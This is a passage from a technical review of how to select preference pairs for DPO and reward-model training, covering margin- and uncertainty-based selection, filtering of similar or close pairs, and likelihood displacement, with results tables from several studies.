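Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, applied the 50% rule to DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B on an initial set of labelled pairs and had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts. They calculated the margin for all 28 possible pairs per prompt from the rewards implied by the DPO model. They then compared choosing the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, and the first two responses, which amounts to random pairing. The reward model PairRM supplied the labels.

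Pairs with small margins gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and pairs with large margins gave the worst. This held whether PairRM or GPT-4 judged the responses. Over three further rounds of 5,000 labels each, selecting pairs with small margins improved the model in every round, while random pairing improved it modestly at first and then made it worse.

When Yang and colleagues ranked all 20,000 pairs together by margin, training on the 15,000 with the smallest margins gave a higher win rate than training on the full set. The 5,000 pairs with the largest margins seem to have made the model worse, so leaving them out improved the result as well as saving labels.

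Predictability doesn't fully explain this. The DPO model agreed with about 55% of the labels on the small-margin pairs and only 63% on the large-margin ones. It was wrong about more than a third of the pairs on which it was most confident, so it should have had plenty to learn from those labels. The policy had also moved further from the reference policy on the large-margin pairs, which may have contributed to the harm. Yang and colleagues acknowledge another limitation: they treated every label as requiring the same effort. PairRM can compare two almost equal responses as easily as any others, but a person may need much longer and still choose arbitrarily.

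Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used a similar score to filter four existing datasets, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. They trained reward models and DPO policies on this 10%, on a random 10%, and on the full dataset. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, both in per cent.

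| Dataset | Accuracy: smallest gaps | Accuracy: random tenth | Accuracy: all pairs | Win rate: smallest gaps | Win rate: random tenth | Win rate: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

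The selected tenth beat the random tenth in all eight comparisons. It clearly beat the full dataset only in DPO training on Skywork and RLHFlow. On Skywork, even the random tenth gave a better policy than the full dataset, so part of that gain did not depend on which pairs were kept.

These results are weaker evidence about uncertainty than they seem. Qi and colleagues subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's and kept the pairs with the lowest values, including negative ones. A negative value means that the scoring model rated the rejected response higher, contradicting the label. If this happens in more than a tenth of pairs, the selected tenth contains only such pairs. That is plausible, since Djuhera and colleagues found higher rates of disagreement in four open datasets. The method may therefore select confident mistakes by the scoring model, or errors in the labels,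 rather than close calls. It also requires the annotators' choices, so it cannot be used to choose which pairs to send them.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested the 50% rule in a simulation with no language model. They gave each of 100 items a known value, simulated noisy comparisons between them, and measured how well each method recovered the values. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, runs in rounds like a chess tournament and pairs items for which p(1−p) is high. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to beat it, and comparing every pair of items and counting wins needed more than 15,000. A standard Swiss tournament, which pairs items with similar running scores, finished after about 500 comparisons but gave less accurate estimates.

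The 50% rule suits this problem because each item has its own value. A close result between two items shows that their values are similar, which is useful even if the items are equally good. A reward model for text instead has to learn features that apply to new prompts and responses, and comparing two near-identical answers reveals nothing about those features. Developers also rarely need an accurate ranking of 100 responses to one prompt.

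### Disagreement among a hundred reward models

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for the disagreement rule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model. For each prompt, the current policy generates sixteen responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The reward model ends in an ensemble of 100 small networks, each of which computes its own reward from the same internal representation of a response. Every pair has 100 predicted preferences, and the algorithm sends the pair with the greatest variance among them for labelling. The reward model and the policy both update after each batch of 64 labels, before the policy generates responses for the next batch.

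Each member of the ensemble adds the output of a trainable network to that of a fixed network with random weights. The fixed networks make the members disagree about unfamiliar responses. As more pairs are labelled, the trainable networks learn to compensate, so the members disagree less about similar pairs. The extra networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with two prompts. The first is to classify a comment about water-rich vegetables as positive or negative. The pair with the least variance (the "infomin" pair) was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most variance (the "infomax" pair) was "positive" and "Neutral." The second prompt is a question about the main reason for a 1933 US order against hoarding gold. The infomin responses gave the same answer in almost the same words, while the infomax responses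 gave that answer with different explanations.

The responses in both infomin pairs are so similar that each member of the ensemble should give them nearly equal rewards. Their predictions are then all close to 50%, so the variance is tiny, but the 50% rule would rate these pairs highly. The researchers made the examples before training the reward model on any labels, so at that stage choosing pairs by variance meant choosing responses with different content.

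With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched the win rate that a conventional offline method reached with 200,000. Both win rates are against the original Gemma model on 1,000 new prompts.

### Online training and pair choice

The tenfold saving combines two changes. The offline method collected all its responses from the original model, trained a reward model on the labels, and only then trained the policy. The full method updated the policy after every batch and chose pairs by disagreement. Asghari and colleagues also tested the first change alone, in an online version that sampled sixteen responses and updated in the same way but picked two of the sixteen at random for labelling.

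Training online with random pairs did much better than the offline method, and choosing pairs by the disagreement rule added another substantial gain. Asghari and colleagues show these gains as curves and give the tenfold figure only for the two changes together, so the disagreement rule accounts for only part of that saving.

The test isolates the effect of pair choice fairly well. Both versions also trained the policy on pairs that their own reward models had ranked, which required no further labels. The full method replaced the reward model's simple final layer with a larger network, but this change did not help the other methods.

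Online training itself involves several changes. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal. Christiano and colleagues had already seen the general benefit of fresh labels. When they collected labels only at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them. A fourth method in the Google DeepMind experiment, which collected new responses after every 25,600 labels, also did much better than the offline method. Developers who gather preference data in successive batches work more like this, so they should expect a smaller saving than tenfold.

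The labels in this experiment came from a simulator rather than people. The simulator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. It picked each response with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model, so close comparisons received noisy labels. This makes the test more realistic than one in which the higher-scoring response always wins. But the noise took exactly the form assumed by the reward models trained on these labels, and the same simulator calculated the final win rates. The gain could be smaller with labels from people who tire, misread or disagree about what matters.

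Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with the offline one, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, with one label each, so the offline curve has to extend 5,000 times beyond the data. They fitted both curves with the formula

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where w is the win rate, n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. With any positive b, the win rate approaches 100% as n grows. The formula therefore assumes that both methods can reach the same result with enough labels, and it cannot show whether better pairs raise the best result attainable.

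### Uncertainty in the policy itself

DPO has no separate reward model from which to build an ensemble. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, instead measure uncertainty in the policy. They score each pair with the sensitivity vector g from the trace criterion:

$$\sqrt{g^{\top} V^{-1} g}$$

Here V is the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs already selected. The score is high when the margin depends on the parameters in a way that earlier pairs have not covered. Identical responses score zero. V is the covariance matrix from optimal design multiplied by the number of pairs, so ActiveDPO builds a design one pair at a time, recalculating g as the policy changes. Like the trace criterion, the score does not depend on how predictable the label is, so a pair with an obvious winner can still score high.

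Lin and colleagues reduced g, which has one entry per parameter, to 8,192 numbers by calculating gradients for a small set of added parameters and applying a random projection to the result. They also scaled the gradients to equal magnitude, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the unscaled score would favour short responses.

In each round, a model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO chose 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs for labelling. The tests covered three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. ActiveDPO generally earned the highest average reward in all six combinations of model and task, although in one of them the methods were almost level by the last round. The evidence is limited because a reward model both supplied the labels and scored the results, and the scoring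 used only 100 prompts. A competing rule that favours large predicted margins did worse than random selection on Llama-2. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a related rule in online DPO.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether different models need different pairs. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different example answers, then trained each copy separately on three sets of preference data. One set gave the highest win rate for one copy and the lowest for the other. A pair can therefore be less useful for one model than for another, which is a reason to measure uncertainty in the model that will train on the labels. Selection by a different model may still work, since Qi and colleagues had some success with it.

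### Removing ambiguous pairs before choosing

AERO, Singhal and colleagues' method, explicitly tries to exclude pairs whose labels would be close to random. It uses twenty responses per prompt and an ensemble of twenty reward models, each of which selects the response it scores highest. If the selections vary widely, the prompt goes to the annotator, which in these experiments is another reward model. If they mostly agree, the ensemble supplies the label, and only the policy trains on it.

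For a prompt that goes to the annotator, AERO takes the favourite response of one randomly chosen ensemble member and then selects a second response to compare it with. It first removes every candidate for which the members' average entropy exceeds that of a 71% prediction, so a typical member must give one response more than a 71% chance of being preferred. Among the remaining candidates, AERO picks the one whose margin against the first response varies most across the ensemble. This favours pairs on which individual members are confident but contradict each other, and excludes many of the pairs with near-even predictions that Yang and colleagues would label first.

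On AlpacaEval 2.0, AERO outperformed online DPO on randomly sampled pairs while using about half as many labels. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, AERO reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.3% using 31,500 labels, while online DPO reached 12.9% using 64,000. With Llama-3-8B, AERO reached 44.4% using 18,300 labels and online DPO reached 40.5% using 38,400, though these two figures each come from a single training run. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter models differed only within the margin of error. After adjustment for style, AERO scored 17.2%, online DPO 17.7% and the original model 17.0%. AERO also needs more computation. In the main experiment, which used a smaller Llama model, it took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for online DPO.

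Most of the benefit came from choosing which prompts to send to the annotator. When Singhal and colleagues chose the same share of prompts at random, the win rate fell in all three training runs. Removing the ambiguity filter made little difference until the second half of training, when AERO gained a small lead over the version without it.

The filter can also remove pairs on which annotators would agree. A reward model may predict 50% because annotators are split, or because it has not yet learned to tell the responses apart. AERO switches the filter on after eight rounds of labelling, and the filter removed far more pairs immediately afterwards than it did later. Singhal and colleagues explain that the reward models could not yet tell many of the responses apart. Some of the discarded pairs may therefore still have been useful for training the ensemble.

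These experiments were also a poor test of the filter because the reward model used as the annotator always gave the same pair the same label, however close the two responses were. Human annotators often disagree, so a filter would have more ambiguous pairs to remove from human data.

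## The case for discarding pairs that are too alike

AERO discards some close pairs because annotators would label them almost at random. Many developers go further and keep only pairs with a clear gap in quality. They argue that a close pair costs as much to label as any other, that its label is little better than chance, and that training on it teaches the model errors. DPO can amplify these errors because it gives the most weight to labels that contradict what the policy has learned from other pairs.

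Noisy labels don't necessarily mislead a model, however. The Bradley-Terry model allows for near-even splits on close pairs, and if a dataset contains many similar comparisons, errors in opposite directions cancel out. In practice they may not cancel, because most pairs get only one label, which a model with billions of parameters can memorise. Annotators may also make more mistakes than Bradley-Terry allows for, which would bias what the trained model learns from their labels.

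### How close random pairs are

Random pairing produces many close pairs. Suppose the rewards of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The gap between two random responses then has standard deviation √2 s, and its expected size is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. The table compares this expected gap with the one from best-versus-worst pairing and gives the chance p that an annotator picks the better response at each gap when s = 1. The last column uses the formula from the one-parameter example in optimal design, where a label at gap d provides d²p(1−p) of information.

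| Pair | Expected gap | Better response wins (s = 1) | Information (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 1.13s | 76% | 0.24 |
| Best and worst of 5 | 2.33s | 91% | 0.44 |
| Best and worst of 16 | 3.53s | 97% | 0.34 |

A label on the best and worst of five responses is therefore more reliable than one on a random pair, and in this example nearly twice as informative. With sixteen responses, the label is even more reliable but less informative.

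The figure of 76% overstates how well random pairing does, because it applies to a pair with exactly the average gap. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives an average of about 72.5% over all random pairs when the difference in reward has a variance of 2, as it does here. About 28% of random pairs have a gap below 0.5, where the better response wins at most 62% of the time. Two annotators would agree on about 64% of random pairs, which is within the 60% to 75% that Melo and colleagues consider typical, so s = 1 is a reasonable assumption.

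A developer can improve label accuracy by finding more careful annotators or by generating responses that vary more in quality. Sun and colleagues calculate that a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raises accuracy from 67.5% to 84.3%. They also suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which widens the average gap in quality. That could help train a reward model but not a DPO policy, because the DPO loss is valid only if both responses share a prompt.

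In the same paper, Sun and colleagues also give a reason to prefer close pairs. Their bound on the error in an estimated margin is divided by p(1−p), where p is the probability that one response beats the other, so the bound loosens as the winner becomes more predictable. They conclude that annotators should compare responses that are relatively close in reward.

### Choosing dissimilar responses before labelling

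Nobody knows the rewards before annotators start work, so a developer who wants to avoid paying for close pairs has to estimate which pairs are close. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, use the similarity of the texts. They pass each response through the language model without its prompt and average the model's final internal activations over all tokens to get a list of numbers called an embedding. They then calculate the cosine similarity of every two embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and lower otherwise, and send the least similar pair for labelling. The embeddings barely changed during DPO training, so a developer can choose all the pairs at the start.

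The first test used SHP-2, a dataset of Reddit questions in which readers' votes determine which of two comments is better. Most questions had three comments and therefore three possible pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on the least similar pair, the most similar pair or a random pair for each question. They measured how far each trained model's implied rewards separated the better and worse comments in held-out data. Avoiding very similar pairs mattered more than finding very different ones. Compared with random pairs, the least similar pairs increased the separation by 3% to 5%, while the most similar pairs reduced it by 10% to 34%.

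A fourth rule gave the largest separation for all three models. It divides the responses to a prompt into two clusters and pairs the response nearest the centre of each, which makes it less likely to pick outliers. When a prompt has three responses, the rule produces a mixture of the least similar pairs and random ones.

This test has two weaknesses. The separation measures how strongly a policy distinguishes the two comments, not how good its own responses are. The researchers had also removed pairs in which the better comment's score was less than 1.5 times the other's, so readers had already shown a fairly clear preference in the pairs that remained.

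Anthropic-HH has only one pair per prompt, so the researchers ranked all its pairs by similarity and trained on the less similar half, the more similar half or a random half. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the model it started from. The less similar half gave a higher win rate than the random half in all six combinations of model and task, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Each win rate was measured on 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so none of the individual differences is convincing. The paper's stated margin of error, 0.0074, appears to be a misprint for 0.074. The more similar half beat the random half in three of the six combinations, so these results don't suggest that similar pairs are especially harmful.

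The researchers also estimated that selecting dissimilar pairs reduced the number of labels needed to reach a given separation on Anthropic-HH by 28% to 65%. To see whether label errors explained the advantage, they had GPT-4 relabel 200 pairs from each group. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded labels least often on the similar pairs. This fits the noise argument, although GPT-4 may itself be less reliable on such pairs.

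Text similarity is an imperfect guide to the gap in reward between two responses. Two explanations of inflation can use different examples and be equally good, while two nearly identical ones can differ in quality because one contains a false sentence. A rule based only on text difference can also select a strange response just because it is unlike the others.

Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, address the problem of strange responses. Their method, AEPO, generates up to 128 responses per prompt and picks the two with the highest combined score:

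$$\text{score}(y_1,y_2)=\bar u(y_1)+\bar u(y_2)-\lambda\,u(y_1,y_2)$$

Here u is the cosine similarity of two responses' embeddings, and ū(y) is the average similarity of a response to all the others. The first two terms favour typical responses, which tend to be better, and the last term penalises pairs whose responses are alike. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them.

Jinnai and Honda gave every method the same labelling budget. Best-versus-worst pairing requires a score for every response, so with eight responses per prompt it could cover only a quarter of the prompts. A reward model was used in place of annotators. A different reward model, Eurus, compared the trained models with the original. The table shows the win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

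| Method | AlpacaFarm instructions | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 57.1 | 68.3 | 61.5 |
| Best and worst of 4, half of the prompts | 58.2 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| Best and worst of 8, a quarter of the prompts | 58.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | 60.3 | 71.6 | 62.1 |

AEPO did best on two of the three tasks. The exception was helpfulness, where it scored slightly below random pairing under a second reward model, PairRM. Jinnai and Honda suggest that a model can learn helpfulness from a small number of very good responses.

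When λ is set to 0, AEPO picks two typical responses even if they are almost the same. The win rate on AlpacaFarm then fell to 55.3%, below that of random pairing, even though the prompts and the number of labels were unchanged.

AEPO saves labels, but a developer with a larger labeling budget could get better results. Scoring all 128 responses for every AlpacaFarm prompt and pairing the best with the worst took 64 times as many labels and raised the win rate to 67.3%.

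### Filtering pairs that already have labels

Existing datasets contain many close pairs. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that GPT-4 gave both responses about the same score in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. Training on such a pair with DPO treats one of two nearly tied responses as the winner.

Nath and colleagues keep these pairs for their information about quality and drop only the comparison. Their method trains the model to imitate one of the responses if both scored at least 7 out of 10, and to make one of them less likely if both scored below 4.

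In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) make a more general case for filtering. They add a random error to the margin behind each label, to represent mistakes beyond those in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the error is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The better response then wins 98% of the time when the error is +2 and 50% when it is −2, or 74% overall, compared with 88% without the error. Fitting a model to these labels gives a margin of about 1.05 instead of 2. Errors that favour the better response change its win rate little, because it was already likely to win, while errors against it lower the rate a lot. Deng and colleagues call this "parameter shrinkage" because it pulls the learned parameters towards zero.

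Selecting pairs with large estimated margins has the opposite effect. Some of those estimates are large only because the error favoured the chosen response. The selected labels are then more one-sided than they should be given the true margins, so the learned parameters are too large. Deng and colleagues expect this "parameter inflation" to offset the shrinkage.

The two biases need not be the same size. If every selected pair has a clear winner, the loss keeps falling as the parameters grow, so Deng and colleagues warn that training also needs regularisation or early stopping. Shrinkage may do little harm. If it reduces every margin by the same factor, the ranking of responses is unchanged and the policy stays closer to the reference policy, which a developer can correct by lowering β. Filtering is more useful if errors affect some kinds of comparison more than others.

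Their selection method, BeeS, combines two estimates of each margin. One comes from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a separate reward model. The other is the margin implied by a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, after DPO training on 2,000 random pairs. On UltraFeedback the two estimates were only weakly correlated, so a pair with a large margin on one could have a negative margin on the other. BeeS clips each margin to a fixed range and rescales it to a number between 0 and 1, which it treats as the probability that the label is correct. It combines the two probabilities as follows:

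$$p=\frac{p_1\,p_2}{p_1\,p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two values of 0.8 give a p of 0.94, while 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.5. BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest p. It requires labels showing which response was chosen, so on an existing dataset it reduces training time but not labelling.

Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 6,000 pairs, a tenth of UltraFeedback, and compared the results with those from training on the full set. They repeated this with a version of the dataset whose pairs were the best and worst of five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0. The "Similar pairs" rule is meant to select pairs whose responses are alike.

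| Starting model and responses | Random tenth | Similar pairs | BeeS | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, original responses | 12.3 | 13.9 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| Instruct model, original responses | 22.7 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| Base model, Llama responses | 11.6 | 11.1 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Instruct model, Llama responses | 31.5 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 32.3 |

BeeS beat the full dataset in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.1 points. This suggests that filtering can improve the final model as well as speed up training. However, every run used the same learning rate and two passes over the data, so the models trained on all pairs took ten times as many steps. Different settings might have suited the full dataset better. The advantage also varied with the model. With Qwen-2.5, it was 6.5 points at 7 billion parameters but only 0.2 at 14 billion.

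The rule for selecting similar pairs beat random selection in three of the four settings. This is some evidence against the view that similar pairs teach a model little.

In a smaller but more direct test of margins, Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, with either margin estimate. On UltraFeedback, near-zero pairs gave win rates of 73.3% and 77.1%, compared with 82.9% for random pairs and 91.7% for BeeS. Pairs with the most negative margins, where the estimate contradicted the label, gave 25.8% and 37.0%.

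That last result conflicts with Qi and colleagues, who kept the pairs with the lowest implied margins, including negative ones, and got better results than with random selection. The two groups used different scoring models and kept different shares of the data, but these differences don't obviously explain the conflict. Margins depend heavily on the model that estimates them, so a rule such as "keep the close pairs" or "discard the close pairs" is incomplete unless it specifies that model.

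Filtering also helped when new pairs were generated in each of three rounds of training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote responses to 20,000 prompts per round, and the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt were paired. Keeping only the 5,000 pairs that BeeS rated highest in each round raised the final length-controlled win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%. Deng and colleagues found that a second reward model of similar quality gave similar scores to both responses in many of the original pairs. Pairing the best response with the worst gives the widest available gap in one reward model's scores, but that gap may be small or partly due to the model's errors.

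### Pair-mining rules in current pipelines

Developers who use AI judges can score every response and then choose pairs by explicit rules, as in LLM-jp-4. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* for a model that answers questions about images. For each question, other models write a rubric, a checklist of essential and additional criteria weighted from 1 to 3. The model being trained writes 32 responses. A judge scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the weighted sum is the response's reward.

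The 32 responses form 496 possible pairs, which the researchers reduce with five rules:

1. The chosen response must get full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit.
2. The rejected response must fail an essential criterion or get partial credit on at least two.
3. The gap in reward must be at least 5.
4. Of the remaining pairs, keep the four with the largest gaps.
5. No response may appear in more than two pairs.

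Yu and colleagues call the fourth rule "Maximum Learning Capacity" because they assume a model learns most from the widest gap. Their tests give the rule little support. The full method scored 61.01 on an internal benchmark. Choosing at random among the pairs that passed the other rules scored 60.76, and choosing the smallest permitted gaps scored 59.96. Removing the requirements for essential criteria reduced the score to 58.36, and removing the limit on repeated responses reduced it to 59.34.

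All three versions of the fourth rule used pairs with a gap of at least 5, so the experiment does not test whether discarding close pairs helps. It suggests that maximising the gap adds little once a developer has discarded those pairs. A difference of 0.25 points could easily be due to chance. The first rule also requires a good chosen response, which advocates of the delta learning hypothesis consider unnecessary if the difference between the responses is clear.

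Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (*DharmaOCR*, 2026) apply a similar filter to pairs for models that transcribe scanned documents in Brazilian Portuguese. They collected five transcriptions of each of 23,726 pages, four from trained models and one reference version, which gave ten pairs per page and 237,260 in total. A large model scored each transcription from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, accuracy, formatting and whether it followed the required output format. After filtering on the scores, removing outliers and checking samples by hand, they kept 49,170 pairs, or about 21%.

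Cardoso and colleagues made an exception for the worst transcriptions. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same words until they reach the length limit, and they kept these outputs as rejected responses whenever they could. In one of the two models they released, DPO reduced the share of benchmark pages with this fault from 1.61% to 0.20%, or from eight pages to one. In a weaker model, the share fell from 16.1% to 4.0%. They didn't compare the filtered pairs with random or unfiltered ones, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

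### Why the widest gap is not the best

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, choosing the pair with the widest reward gap stopped helping as the number of sampled responses grew. The researchers generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst for each prompt. With two responses per prompt, which amounts to random pairing, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 23.8% to 31.9%. It reached 45.2% with five responses and 46.9% with twenty, before falling to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Two other models did not benefit from more responses, and a fourth improved slightly before declining.

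The researchers then chose responses by their position in each prompt's reward distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The table gives the length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt.

| Position of rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: nearest μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Nearest μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Nearest μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
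| Nearest μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| Nearest μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Nearest μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

The close pairs at the bottom of the table did badly, which is consistent with the case for discarding them. But the lowest-scoring response was also a poor choice, and replacing it with one near μ − 2σ improved the win rate by 7 to 11 points. The main experiments used four models and 200 responses per prompt, and pairing a response at μ + 2σ with one at μ − 2σ was usually the best of 21 combinations.

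The researchers offer two explanations. The first is saturation. The expected gap between the best and worst of n responses grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), and once the gap is large, the loss is close to zero and there is little left to learn. The second is that the model overfits to extreme responses unlike those it typically writes.

We can use the table to test the saturation explanation. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest of 400 responses lies about 3σ above the mean and the lowest about 3σ below it. Pairing the highest with μ − 2σ therefore gives the same expected gap, about 5σ, as pairing μ + 2σ with the lowest. The win rates were 49.1% and 39.4%, respectively. Since the expected gaps are equal, their size can't explain the ten-point difference.

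The saturation explanation also mistakenly puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss. That loss uses the policy's own implied rewards, which start out equal for the two responses in every pair. A large gap between the reward model's scores therefore does not make the loss small at the start of training, though the loss can become small later if the policy quickly learns to separate the responses.

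Overfitting explains the results better, because pairs of the highest and lowest responses produced the lowest training loss but not the highest win rate. The worst of 400 responses may have an obvious fault, such as breaking off or turning into nonsense, and a model can learn to avoid that without learning what separates a good answer from an ordinary one. This is a conjecture, because the researchers did not report what was wrong with the lowest responses. It would also explain why Cardoso and colleagues benefited from keeping extreme failures, which they wanted to train out of the model. The test of saturation also assumes that the distribution is symmetric. If the worst responses are much further from the mean than the best ones, pairs that include them have wider gaps, and gap size could still matter.

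The special role of μ − 2σ is less certain. Locating that point takes many responses, so the researchers recommend the simpler rule of pairing the best of all the sampled responses with the worst of five random ones. In a normal distribution, the expected position of the worst of five is only μ − 1.16σ, although they describe it as a good substitute for μ − 2σ. The rule still works because the exact position hardly matters. When the best response was the chosen one, every rejected response from the mean down to μ − 2σ gave a win rate between 48.2% and 49.1%. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

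Sampling more responses also brings limited gains. The recommended rule reached 49.1% with 400 responses per prompt, compared with 45.2% for the usual method of pairing the best and worst of five. An earlier group reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with only five responses.

Annotator noise cannot explain why the close pairs in this experiment did so badly, because the labels came from a reward model that always ranks the same two responses in the same order. The model may still fail to predict which of two excellent responses the benchmark's judge would prefer, so its labels on those pairs could be consistent but wrong. Some researchers propose instead that training on very similar responses can make good ones less probable even when every label is correct.

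## Why training on similar pairs can lower the probability of good responses

Close pairs can do harm even when their labels are consistent. One possible reason is likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of chosen responses during training.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so the loss can improve while both responses become less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, any probability the pair loses goes to other responses.

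Suppose a question has three possible answers, "No", "Never" and "Yes", and an annotator has chosen "No" over "Never". The table shows two policies that training could produce, with β set to 1.

| Policy | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0.69 |
| Chosen response rises | 66.0% | 4.0% | 30.0% | 0.31 |
| Chosen response falls | 21.0% | 1.3% | 77.7% | 0.31 |

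"No" starts out 6 times as likely as "Never" and ends up about 16 times as likely under both trained policies, so their loss is the same. But the second trained policy usually gives the opposite of the answer the annotator chose.

### How similar responses fall together

If the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer, DPO would raise the score of "No" and lower that of "Never" by the same amount. "No" would then always become more probable, so the result in the last row could not occur.

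Real models compute every token's score from the same hidden embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. The score is the inner product of this list and the token's unembedding, another list that the model stores for each token. A change to the hidden embedding can therefore shift every token's score at once.

In the example, suppose each unembedding is a single number, 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". If the unembeddings stay fixed, the only way to widen the gap between "No" and "Never" is to lower the hidden embedding. Lowering it by 1 changes the three scores by −1, −2 and +1, as in the last row of the table. The score for "No" falls along with the score for "Never" because their unembeddings point in the same direction.

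Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, analysed this effect in general, treating the hidden embeddings as directly trainable. For one-token responses, they proved that the chosen response's probability falls more when the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings have a larger inner product. The tokens that gain the most probability are aligned with the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one. Subtracting cancels what the two tokens have in common, so the remaining direction can favour a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

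They demonstrated the effect by training models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose. Earlier work had attributed the effect to long responses or interference between training examples, but these models were trained on one-word responses and a single example.

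Displacement also occurred when the two answers were opposites. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, the largest fall among the reported examples. Variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained the most probability, so the answer kept its meaning. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In these examples, the similarity of the two answers affected where the lost probability went more than how much was lost.

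### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all token positions in the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The first term estimates how much lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. The second estimates how much training on the chosen response's own tokens raises its probability. A higher score predicts more displacement. If H_w has length 1, the score is 0 when the two sums are identical, −1 when they are at right angles, and 1 when H_l points the same way as H_w but is twice as long. Longer responses tend to have longer sums, so pairs with a long rejected response tend to score high. A length-normalised version corrects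 for this by using averages instead of sums.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the CHES ranking and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted displacement. Discarding pairs with similar wording may therefore leave in the pairs that cause the problem. CHES also depends on which response the annotator chose, so a developer has to pay for labels before filtering by it.

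### When safety training made models less safe

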